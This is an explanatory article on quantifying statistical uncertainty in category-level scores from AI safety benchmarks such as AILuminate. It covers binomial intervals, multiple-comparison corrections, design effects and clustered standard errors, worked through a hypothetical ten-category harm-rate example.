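# Statistical uncertainty in category scores from one shared evaluation set

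## Category scores and their sources of error

An AI evaluation is a test in which a program sends a set of prompts to a language model, collects the responses and passes each one to a grader. The grader may be a person, software or another language model. Evaluators usually sort the prompts into categories, such as types of hazard or school subjects, and report an average score for each one. This category score may be an accuracy or a harm rate, which is the proportion of responses that the grader labels harmful. Each score has some statistical error because it is based on a limited number of prompts. The scores from one run also share a model, a grader and often a way of writing prompts, so their errors may be related.

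AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, is a large-scale example of this arrangement. Its official set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crimes, privacy and hate (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Each tested system receives an overall grade, from Poor to Excellent, and a grade for each category. Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts. MLCommons let them produce some as variants of a single seed if they handed over the templates, so some prompts in a category share an origin.

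### A running example

A smaller, hypothetical evaluation keeps the arithmetic easy. It has ten hazard categories of 100 prompts each. For each category, its makers chose 20 scenarios (the underlying harmful requests) and put each one into the same five phrasing templates. A phrasing template is a fixed form of words, such as a blunt question or a request for a scene in a novel, and all ten categories use the same five. The model answers each prompt once, and the numbers of harmful responses by category are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 14. The overall harm rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%, and the category rates range from 0% to 14%.

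### What a score estimates

The 14% describes only the 100 responses that were graded. Readers usually want to know the rate that would appear if the evaluation could go on forever. This target quantity is the true value of the score for a stated population of prompts and responses under a stated grading rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the same distinction for predictive models, between the empirical error on the evaluation data and the expected error on new cases from the same population.

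The standard error is the standard deviation that the score would show over many repetitions of the evaluation. For a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ independent prompts, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual estimate and the 95% confidence interval built on it:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}},\qquad \hat p \pm 1.96\times \mathrm{SE}.$$

With $\hat p = 0.14$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points and the interval runs from 7.2% to 20.8%. The same formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero for the two categories with no harmful responses, so rare outcomes need a better interval.

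The "95%" refers to coverage, the proportion of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the target quantity. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that coverage describes a long series of intervals from valid models, not any single interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value. The requirement for valid models is equally important because, if the prompts are not independent, the formula still produces an interval labeled 95%, but the actual coverage may be much lower.

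### Three sources of randomness

If the makers of the invented evaluation ran it again from the beginning, its category scores could differ for three reasons. The makers might think of other scenarios or templates. The model might answer the same prompt differently, because language models choose their words partly at random. The grader might assess the same response differently. Ghosh and colleagues list these three sources of error for AILuminate and judge grader error to be the largest.

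The randomness of responses is easy to underestimate. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models, five times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts did not get the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) all 20 times. Some of that variation comes from changing the temperature, but five runs at the highest temperature alone still gave different labels for 13% to 24% of prompts. The grader also accounts for a little of the variation. Instability varied greatly by topic. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and, for one model, classed 89% of copyright prompts as unstable but none of the 15 self-harm prompts. A single response per prompt can therefore be nearly enough for some categories but quite inadequate for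 others.

Prompt randomness and response randomness add up in a simple way. Let $x_i$ be the probability that prompt $i$ draws a harmful response. Both Miller and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, apply the law of total variance, which for a harm rate from independent prompts with one response each gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(x)}_{\text{which prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}[x(1-x)]}_{\text{which responses}}\Big).$$

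In the category with 14 harmful responses, every prompt might have a 14% chance of drawing one, in which case the first term is zero and all the variance comes from the responses. Alternatively, 14 prompts might always draw one and the other 86 never do, which makes the second term zero. One response per prompt cannot distinguish these cases, because the total variance is the same in both, but repeated responses can. Averaging $K$ responses to each prompt also divides the second term by $K$, but leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's worked case, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

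Grader error does not fit well into a formula that divides everything by $n$. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models grade 141 prompt-and-response pairs based on AILuminate's public prompts. Differences between graders, alone or combined with the item or the wording of the prompt, made up 73% of the variance of the average score. Adding items would not have averaged away the main part of this variance, because a lenient grader is lenient on every item. The exact share is uncertain because the study used only three graders and 36 underlying prompts. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no grader, Messing found that differences between questions within a subject were the largest source of variance, at 72%.

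### Fixed prompts or a population of prompts

Whether all of this error counts depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Wang's example is a driving test with a published list of questions: if those questions are all that matters, the luck of drawing them is no error at all, and only the variation in answers remains. Most evaluations claim more. They use their prompts as a sample of the requests that a model might meet, and then the luck of the draw counts even for a model that always answers the same way. Psychologists face the same choice when they want conclusions about [all words or pictures of a kind, and *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*

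, a tutorial on the method, treats the stimuli as a random sample for that purpose.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST, uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy on the wider population. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares intervals for both on a set of science questions. The simple formula above gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy are wider than necessary. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the population.

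In the running example the choice has three versions, because the makers drew both scenarios and templates.

| Prompts the harm rate should describe | Errors that count | Correlations that matter |
|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 prompts | Responses and rulings | None from shared scenarios or templates |
| New scenarios in the same five templates | Also the draw of scenarios | Between the five prompts of one scenario |
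| New scenarios in new templates | Also the draw of templates | Also between prompts with the same template, in every category |

The last column depends on what would change if the evaluation were repeated. If the prompts stay fixed, a scenario that the model handles badly appears every time, and only the separately sampled responses and any randomness in the grading vary. If the scenarios are a sample, that scenario was included by chance, and it affected five results at once. The third version is the most demanding. It includes error from the choice of only five templates, which adding more scenarios would not reduce.

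Naming the population is harder than choosing between rows of a table. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out that a plain average treats the prompts as representative of some target distribution, which is usually undefined for language models. A harm rate on test prompts is also not the rate at which users encounter harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs in a collection of real conversations, where sexual content made up 5.9% and self-harm 0.05%. A 2% failure rate in both categories would mean about one failure in 840 conversations for sexual content and one in 100,000 for self-harm. These figures assume that real requests are as hard to handle as the benchmark's.

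Some recent papers state which errors their intervals cover. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports intervals that cover only the sampling of its 225 vignettes and states that they exclude the effects of rephrasing. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) computes intervals by resampling the evaluated prompts 5,000 times, and reports the spread across random seeds separately.

### Ten intervals read together

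A pointwise interval is one whose stated coverage holds for a single category considered alone. Ten of them make a weaker collective promise than they seem to. If each covers its target with probability 0.95, and the misses are independent, all ten succeed with probability $0.95^{10}$, about 0.60. The chance of at least one miss is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

With AILuminate's 12 categories it would be 46%. Simultaneous bounds are all correct together with the stated probability, so a 95% set contains a miss in at most 5% of evaluations. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) writes both individual and simultaneous bounds as an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, and only the multiplier differs.

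People read a table of harm rates by looking for the worst one, and choosing a category by its score introduces a bias that doesn't arise when the category is chosen before the run. If all ten categories in the example had the same true rate of 4% and their prompts were independent, the highest of the ten scores would still average about 7.2%. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes this upward bias as the winner's curse, and it is strongest when many candidates are close. For ten equal true values and normally distributed errors, the pointwise 95% interval around the highest score misses the true value in about 22% of evaluations, almost always by lying too high. The lowest scores are biased downward, which is more dangerous for anyone choosing the category that looks safest.

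Simultaneous bounds protect against this without any model of how the reader chooses. In *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), Zrnic and Fithian give the reason in one line:

$$P(\text{the selected category's bound misses})\le P(\text{any bound misses}).$$

If the right-hand side is at most 5%, so is the left, whether the reader picks the worst category, the best or the most surprising. This requires wider intervals, and some of the extra width is unnecessary when one category is far from the rest. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports that one risk measure, persistence, is higher for sexual content than for each of three other categories, even with simultaneous intervals for the three differences. For a second measure, escalation, the category intervals overlap so much that the paper does not rank the categories.

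### Correlation within and between categories

The 14 harmful responses in the invented evaluation could come from just three scenarios if the model responded harmfully to nearly all five phrasings of each. Chance is much more likely to produce three such scenarios than 14 separate failures on independent prompts. If the prompts were independent and the true rate were 4% in every category, the highest category count would reach 14 in fewer than one evaluation in a thousand.

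The effect of such links depends on where the linked prompts sit. Write $y_i$ for the result on prompt $i$, 1 if harmful and 0 if not, and $\hat p_k$ for the score of category $k$. With $n$ prompts in each category,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_k)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\in k}\sum_{j\in k}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,y_j),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat p_k,\hat p_l)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\in k}\sum_{j\in l}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,y_j).$$

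The first sum runs over pairs of prompts within one category. Positive correlation within these pairs raises the category's standard error. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation multiplies the variance. In the example, each category has 4,950 pairs, of which 200 share a scenario and 950 share a template.

The second sum runs over pairs from two different categories. It affects how the two categories' errors combine, but not either standard error. The chance that at least one of the ten pointwise intervals misses ranges from 5%, if they always miss together, to 50%, if no two ever do. The average number of misses per evaluation is 0.5 in either case. Max-t bounds account for this dependence by taking their multiplier from the distribution of the largest standardized error across categories.

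Each scenario in the example belongs to only one category, so scenarios enter only the first sum. Templates enter both sums, because 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs of prompts between any two categories share a template. If the makers happened to choose a template that the model handles badly, all ten harm rates would rise. The differences between categories would be less affected, because an error common to two scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

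## Bounds for all categories when prompts are independent

Suppose for now that all 1,000 prompts in the running example had been written independently, with no shared scenarios or templates. The number of harmful responses in a category then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. The bounds for this case are old and mostly simple, but choosing the one that fits the claim an evaluator wants to make is harder.

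### Intervals for a single category

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score works badly for rare outcomes, even with many prompts. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed the interval's exact coverage. With a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592, because the interval from a sample with exactly one event now ends just below 0.5%. The interval also fails when a category has no harmful responses, because the estimated standard error is then zero. With a true harm rate of 1%, this happens in 37% of evaluations that use 100 prompts.

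Two better intervals consist of every rate $p$ under which the observed count would not be surprising. They differ in how they measure surprise. The first, which Brown and colleagues trace to Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, keeps the normal approximation but uses the standard error that $p$ itself would imply:

$$|\hat p-p|\le \kappa\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

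where $\kappa$ is the multiplier, 1.96 for 95%. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$. With $x$ harmful responses among $n$, its solutions are the ends of the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{x+\kappa^2/2}{n+\kappa^2}\;\pm\;\frac{\kappa\sqrt n}{n+\kappa^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{\kappa^2}{4n}}.$$

The interval runs from 8.5% to 22.1% for the category with 14 harmful responses, and from 0 to $\kappa^2/(n+\kappa^2)$, or 3.7%, for a category with none.

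The second interval avoids the normal approximation. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, defined limits that are correct in a specified percentage of repeated samples. The lower limit $\underline p$ and upper limit $\overline p$ of their interval solve

$$P(X\ge x\mid \underline p)=\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad P(X\le x\mid \overline p)=\frac{\alpha}{2},$$

where $X$ is a binomial count and $\alpha$ is the error allowance, 0.05 for a 95% interval. With 14 harmful responses the limits are 7.9% and 22.4%.

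The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage never falls below its nominal level, and some regulators require exact intervals for that reason, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). But the coverage of a 95% interval is often well above 95%, and Brown and colleagues consider the method wastefully conservative unless the guarantee has to be strict. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred prompts, and supports this with simulations. It also advises treating each sub-task of a large benchmark separately, because a large total does not make the estimate for a small category more precise.

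Safety claims often need only an upper limit, and then the whole error allowance can go on that side. For a category with no harmful responses, the Clopper–Pearson limit has a closed form. The chance of seeing none in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives

$$\overline p = 1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

With $n=100$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the upper bound is 2.95%. The Wilson formula with the one-sided multiplier of 1.645 would give 2.6%, which is too low because if the true rate were just above 2.6%, nearly 7% of evaluations would produce a clean sample, more than the allowed 5%. Brown and colleagues warn that the skewness of the binomial distribution degrades one-sided intervals more than two-sided ones.

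The zero-event bound also holds when the target $p$ is the average risk over a fixed set of prompts. If prompt $i$ draws a harmful response with probability $x_i$, the chance of seeing no harmful responses is the product of the terms $(1-x_i)$. A product of positive numbers with a given average is greatest when they are all equal, so this chance is at most $(1-p)^n$. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson equations to repeated responses to a single prompt. Independence is a safe assumption in that setting because the model generates each response separately. A sample with no harmful responses still gives a lower limit of zero, however many responses it contains, and the paper develops another method to show that a small risk exists.

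### From one interval to ten

Let $A_k$ be the event that the interval for category $k$ misses its target. The probability that at least one of $m$ intervals misses cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap between the events more than once:

$$P(A_1\cup\dots\cup A_m)\le\sum_{k=1}^{m}P(A_k).$$

The Bonferroni correction gives each of the $m$ intervals an error allowance of $\alpha/m$. These allowances sum to $\alpha$, so by the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, all the intervals contain their true values with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For ten categories and $\alpha = 0.05$, each interval gets an allowance of 0.5%, or 0.25% in each tail, and the two-sided normal multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.81. This makes the intervals 43% wider, and recovering the original width would take about twice as many prompts. The multiplier grows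 slowly as categories are added, reaching only 3.48 for a hundred.

The union bound holds however the errors are related. If they are independent, the probability that all the intervals succeed is simply a product. Setting $(1-\alpha')^m=1-\alpha$ gives each interval the Šidák allowance

$$\alpha'=1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}.$$

For ten categories this is 0.512% instead of 0.5%, and the multiplier is 2.80.

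The errors are independent when the categories share no prompts and all the prompts are independent, because each category's count then depends only on its own 100 results, which are independent of the results in other categories. Using the same model for all ten scores does not make their errors correlated, since the model's general tendencies are part of the true rates and an error is only a departure from a true rate. A consistently lenient grader does not make the errors correlated either, if the target quantity is defined by that grader's rule.

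When categories are independent, other methods can barely improve on the Bonferroni correction. Ten Bonferroni intervals with exactly 99.5% coverage each would all succeed in $0.995^{10}$, or 95.1%, of evaluations, which is only 0.1 percentage points above the 95% target. Max-t bounds would be no tighter than Šidák's, because the largest of ten independent absolute standardized errors stays below Šidák's multiplier, 2.80, in 95% of evaluations. Estimating the correlations from data would only add noise, because the true correlations are zero.

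Šidák's own result covers more than the independent case. Šidák (1967), in *Rectangular Confidence Regions for the Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions*, proved that if $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ are jointly normal with mean zero, then for any positive constants $c_k$ and any correlations

$$P(|Z_1|\le c_1,\dots,|Z_m|\le c_m)\ge\prod_{k=1}^{m}P(|Z_k|\le c_k).$$

Two-sided normal intervals calculated as if the errors were independent are therefore still safe when the errors are correlated, though they may be wider than necessary. For one-sided bounds, an earlier inequality by David Slepian, which Šidák cites, gives the same protection if no correlation is negative. Bonferroni doesn't require this condition and increases the multiplier by only 0.01, so it is a reasonable default.

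### The example worked

The table gives 95% limits for two of the example's categories, first for each alone and then with a Bonferroni correction for all ten. Šidák's correction would change the limits by less than 0.1 percentage points.

| Method | 0 of 100, alone | 0 of 100, all ten | 14 of 100, alone | 14 of 100, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0–0% | 0–0% | 7.2–20.8% | 4.3–23.7% |
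| Wilson | 0–3.7% | 0–7.3% | 8.5–22.1% | 6.9–26.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 0–3.6% | 0–5.8% | 7.9–22.4% | 6.0–26.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson, upper bound only | 2.95% | 5.16% | 21.0% | 25.1% |

A clean category thus supports the claim "below 3%" if the evaluation's makers chose it in advance and report nothing else, but only "below 5.2%" if it is one of ten categories whose upper bounds must all hold at once. The correction does not fix the normal approximation for a clean category.

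Simultaneous bounds also allow comparisons that nobody planned. With the two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals, the category with 14 harmful responses has a rate of at least 6.0%, and each clean category has a rate of at most 5.8%. All ten intervals hold together with 95% confidence, so a reader can conclude that the first category has a higher rate than the two clean ones, even after choosing these three because their results were the most extreme.

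The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson limits are close for a single category but differ more when a correction for multiple categories raises the confidence level of each interval. Brown and colleagues show that a nominal 99% Wilson interval has only about 89% coverage when the true rate is near $0.12/n$. Ten simultaneous intervals need a confidence level of 99.5% each for 95% joint coverage. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 0.1%, at least one harmful response appears in 9.5% of evaluations, and the corrected Wilson interval then lies wholly above the true rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval is therefore the safer choice for simultaneous bounds on rare harms, despite the general preference for Wilson intervals.

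### Matching the guarantee to the decision

An evaluator who publishes a bound for every category needs simultaneous bounds. A weaker guarantee is enough for an evaluator who only wants to list the categories whose true harm rate is below, for example, 10%, so that they can skip manual review. The evaluator then runs a one-sided test for each category. The p-value is the probability of getting the observed number of harmful responses or fewer if the true rate were exactly 10%, so a small p-value is evidence that the category's rate is below 10%.

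| Harmful responses | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.00003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.0078 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
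| 6 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.005 and passes five categories. Holm's method (*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, 1979) can pass more under the same limit on the overall error rate. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $\alpha/m$, the second with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first failure. In the example, the category with three harmful responses now passes too, because its p-value of 0.0078 is below its threshold of 0.0100. The next category fails.

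Holm's proof uses the union bound. Suppose $m_0$ categories are really at or above the limit. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, all of their p-values exceed $\alpha/m_0$. In that case, when the procedure first reaches one of these categories, it has not yet passed any of the $m_0$, so at least $m_0$ categories remain and the current threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The category therefore fails, and the procedure stops without passing any category that is at or above the limit.

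The gain can be substantial. In Holm's illustration of ten independent tests, four have no effect to find, four have a very large one and two have a moderate one. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects with probability 0.44, and the sequential procedure does so with probability 0.57. Hochberg (1988), in *A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance*, used the same ordered p-values to derive a procedure that can pass still more categories, though in the example it passes the same six. Holm's procedure improves only the list of categories that pass. As Holm points out, it cannot produce smaller confidence sets than Bonferroni's, so an evaluator who wants to print a bound beside each name must still report 5.16% for a clean category.

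#### False discovery and false coverage rates

Both Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any wrong name on the list. The false discovery rate is a more lenient criterion. It is the expected proportion of wrong names among those listed, counted as zero when the list is empty. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below $\alpha$ for independent tests. It finds the largest rank $k$ at which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and passes every category up to that rank. In the example, seven categories pass, because the seventh-smallest p-value, 0.024, is below 0.035. Controlling this rate suits the review decision if a few mistakes among many exemptions would be tolerable. It is poorly suited to a safety certificate, since a low average error rate across categories doesn't protect a customer who relies on just one.

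The false coverage rate applies the same idea to intervals. An evaluator may report intervals only for categories that the results have made interesting, and the rate is the expected proportion of those intervals that miss. Zhao (2022), in *General ways to improve false coverage rate-adjusted selective confidence intervals*, describes the standard method, which Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published in 2005: raise the confidence level of each selected interval. For independent scores and a simple selection rule, choosing $R$ categories out of $m$ calls for a level of

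$$1-\frac{R\alpha}{m}.$$

If the evaluator reports the three highest harm rates out of ten, each interval has a level of 98.5% and a multiplier of 2.43. If the evaluator reports only the highest rate, the level is 99.5%, the same as Bonferroni's. Reporting all ten requires no correction, but the resulting pointwise intervals guarantee only an average of one miss in twenty intervals.

Simultaneous intervals also meet this weaker standard, but *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) points out that intervals meeting it need not be simultaneous. Zhao shows that the Benjamini–Yekutieli intervals are wider than necessary. Frostig and Benjamini (2025), in *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals*, narrow them when selection means passing a threshold in one direction. Their intervals resemble the adjusted ones at the inward end, where selection causes undercoverage,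 and the unadjusted ones at the outward end. These refinements matter much less with ten categories than in genetics, where a study may select from thousands of candidates.

### Declaring every category below a limit

A release decision may depend on whether every category's harm rate is below its limit. No correction for the ten tests is needed in this case. The evaluator can test each category at the ordinary one-sided 5% level and declare them all below their limits only if every one passes. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed it for products such as upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for strength, colorfastness and fire resistance.

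To prove that the risk is at most 5%, suppose the verdict would be false. Then at least one category, $j$, has a true rate at or above its limit. The evaluator can declare success only if all the categories pass, including $j$, so

$$P(\text{all pass})\le P(j\text{ passes})\le 0.05.$$

The argument requires only a valid test in each category, with no assumption about how the categories' errors are related. Berger shows that under mild conditions the risk can reach 5%, so the test is not needlessly cautious. The worst case is a product that just fails one standard and easily meets all the others.

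By the same reasoning, an evaluator can bound the harm rate of the worst category by calculating a one-sided 95% upper bound for each category separately and taking the largest. This can lie below the highest true rate only if the bound for the category with that rate is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the running example, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that no category has a harm rate above 21.0%. The simultaneous upper bound for the category with 14 harmful responses is higher, at 25.1%, because the simultaneous method also gives a bound for each of the other nine.

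Evaluators need a correction for multiple comparisons when they name the categories that passed or report a bound for each one. Suppose ten categories all have a true rate of exactly 1%, and each passes if 299 prompts draw no harmful response. Each category passes by luck with probability just under 5%. All ten almost never pass together, so a single verdict that requires every category to pass is very unlikely to be wrong. But at least one category passes in about 40% of evaluations, and a list of the categories that passed would then contain an error. A table of ten separate bounds has the same problem, because each bound is reported regardless of how the other categories did. Holm's procedure is enough for the list, but the table needs a Bonferroni or Šidák correction.

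### Prompts needed for a clean result

Clopper and Pearson already supplied charts for planning the size of a sample. For a clean result, the zero-event bound gives the answer directly. To put a rate below a limit $L$ with no harmful responses, the evaluator needs $(1-L)^n\le\alpha$, or

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-L)}.$$

For a limit of $L=1\%$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a bound for one category needs $n=299$ prompts. Ten simultaneous bounds need $\alpha=0.005$ and 528 prompts each, or 5,280 in all. Šidák's allowance would save three prompts per category. Concluding only that all ten rates are below 1% needs 299 prompts per category, or 2,990 in all. Since $n$ grows with the logarithm of the number of categories, a hundred simultaneous bounds would need 757 prompts per category. A stricter limit increases $n$ far more, because dividing $L$ by ten multiplies $n$ by about ten.

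These numbers are enough only if the model gives no harmful responses, and a good model can easily fail such a test. If every category had a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, all ten would have no harmful responses in only 5% of evaluations with 299 prompts per category. Evaluators can instead allow one harmful response per category. This requires 473 prompts per category for the 5% test and raises the chance of passing all ten to 42%. Ten simultaneous bounds require 740 prompts per category. Evaluators have to fix this allowance in advance, because adding prompts after a bad result and testing again gives the model extra chances to pass.

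The limits may also differ between categories, and then an equal division of the error allowance is wasteful. The union bound requires only that the separate allowances $\alpha_k$ add up to $\alpha$, and Šidák's inequality likewise permits a different constant for each category. For clean results and small limits $L_k$, the total number of prompts is roughly

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{L_k},$$

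which is smallest when each $\alpha_k$ is proportional to $1/L_k$. The categories with the strictest limits should therefore get the largest share of the allowance. If one category must be below 0.1% and the other nine below 1%, equal shares require 10,048 prompts in total. Giving the strict category ten times the allowance of each of the others reduces the total to 8,964. The evaluator must choose the shares before seeing any results, since moving the allowance afterwards to whichever category needs it would undo the guarantee.

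## Correlated prompts within a category

The prompts in the running example are not independent. A model that responds harmfully to one phrasing of a scenario is more likely than usual to respond harmfully to the other four. We assume the evaluator wants to estimate the harm rate for new scenarios in the same five templates, so this correlation affects the uncertainty in the estimate.

### The design effect

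Suppose a category has $S$ scenarios with $m$ prompts each, so that $n=Sm$. (In the Bonferroni formulas, $m$ was the number of categories; from here on it is the number of prompts per scenario.) Each result $y_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$, which equals $p(1-p)$ for a harm rate $p$. Two results from the same scenario have correlation $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, and results from different scenarios are uncorrelated.

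The variance of the score is $1/n^2$ times the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of results. Each of the $n$ results paired with itself contributes $\sigma^2$. Each result also pairs with the $m-1$ others from its scenario, which gives $n(m-1)$ pairs contributing $\rho\sigma^2$ each. The remaining pairs contribute nothing, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

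The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey sampling, where interviewers often visit several people in one neighborhood. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $m=5$ and $\rho=0.3$, the design effect is 2.2, so the category's 100 prompts give about as much precision as 45 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, 1.48. For the category with 14 harmful responses, it rises from 3.5 to 5.1 percentage points.

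The intraclass correlation is also the share of the variance that lies between scenarios. If scenario $s$ has its own harm rate $p_s$, and results within the scenario are independent given that rate, then $\rho=\mathrm{Var}(p_s)/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the average harm rate. When $p$ is 14%, a $\rho$ of 0.3 means that the scenarios' harm rates have a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

Adding scenarios therefore increases the effective sample size more than adding phrasings does. Doubling the phrasings per scenario to ten raises it only from 45 to 54, while doubling the scenarios raises it to 91. Even with unlimited phrasings, 20 scenarios give an effective sample size of at most $S/\rho$, or 67.

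Scenarios may also have unequal numbers of prompts. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, follows the survey statistician Leslie Kish in treating the average cluster size as a reasonable value for $m$. But Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that the average understates the variance when the correlation is positive, because large clusters contain more pairs. The correct value is $\sum m_s^2/\sum m_s$, where $m_s$ is the size of cluster $s$. If half the scenarios had three prompts and half had seven, this value would be 5.8 and the design effect 2.4, close to the 2.2 given by the average. If half had one prompt and half had nine, they would be 8.2 and 3.2.

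### Clustered standard errors

The design-effect formula needs a value for $\rho$. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends estimates the same variance directly from the results, and it allows clusters of any size. In the notation used here, with $y_{i,s}$ for the result on prompt $i$ of scenario $s$, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\Big(\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(y_{i,s}-\hat p)(y_{j,s}-\hat p)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

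The first term is the squared standard error for independent prompts. The triple sum adds the products of the deviations for every two different prompts in the same scenario. These products roughly cancel when results within scenarios are unrelated, leaving the ordinary standard error. If the results within each scenario always agree, each scenario counts as a single observation.

Suppose the 14 harmful responses came from seven scenarios, with 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 harmful responses. For two harmful responses in one scenario, the deviations from the mean multiply to $0.86^2$, or $0.74$. The product is $-0.12$ for a harmful and a harmless response, and $0.02$ for two harmless ones. Both responses are harmful in 11 of the category's 200 within-scenario pairs, compared with about four expected if responses were independent. The triple sum, which counts each pair twice, is 14.2. Dividing it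 by $100^2$, adding the first term, $0.0347^2$, and taking the square root gives a clustered standard error of 5.1 points. The corresponding $\rho$ is 0.29. If the same 14 responses had come from only three scenarios, with counts of 5, 5 and 4, the clustered standard error would be 7.5 points.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

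| Test | What a cluster shares | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A reading passage | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | A math question, in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | A reading passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

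DROP and RACE-H both cluster questions by passage, but their ratios are very different, partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three. Cluster size cannot explain the whole difference, because RACE-H's implied correlation of roughly 0.1 would give a ratio of only about 1.6 with clusters as large as DROP's. A test's design shows which questions might be correlated, but the strength of the correlation has to be estimated from results. Miller suggests printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions so that readers can at least see the structure.

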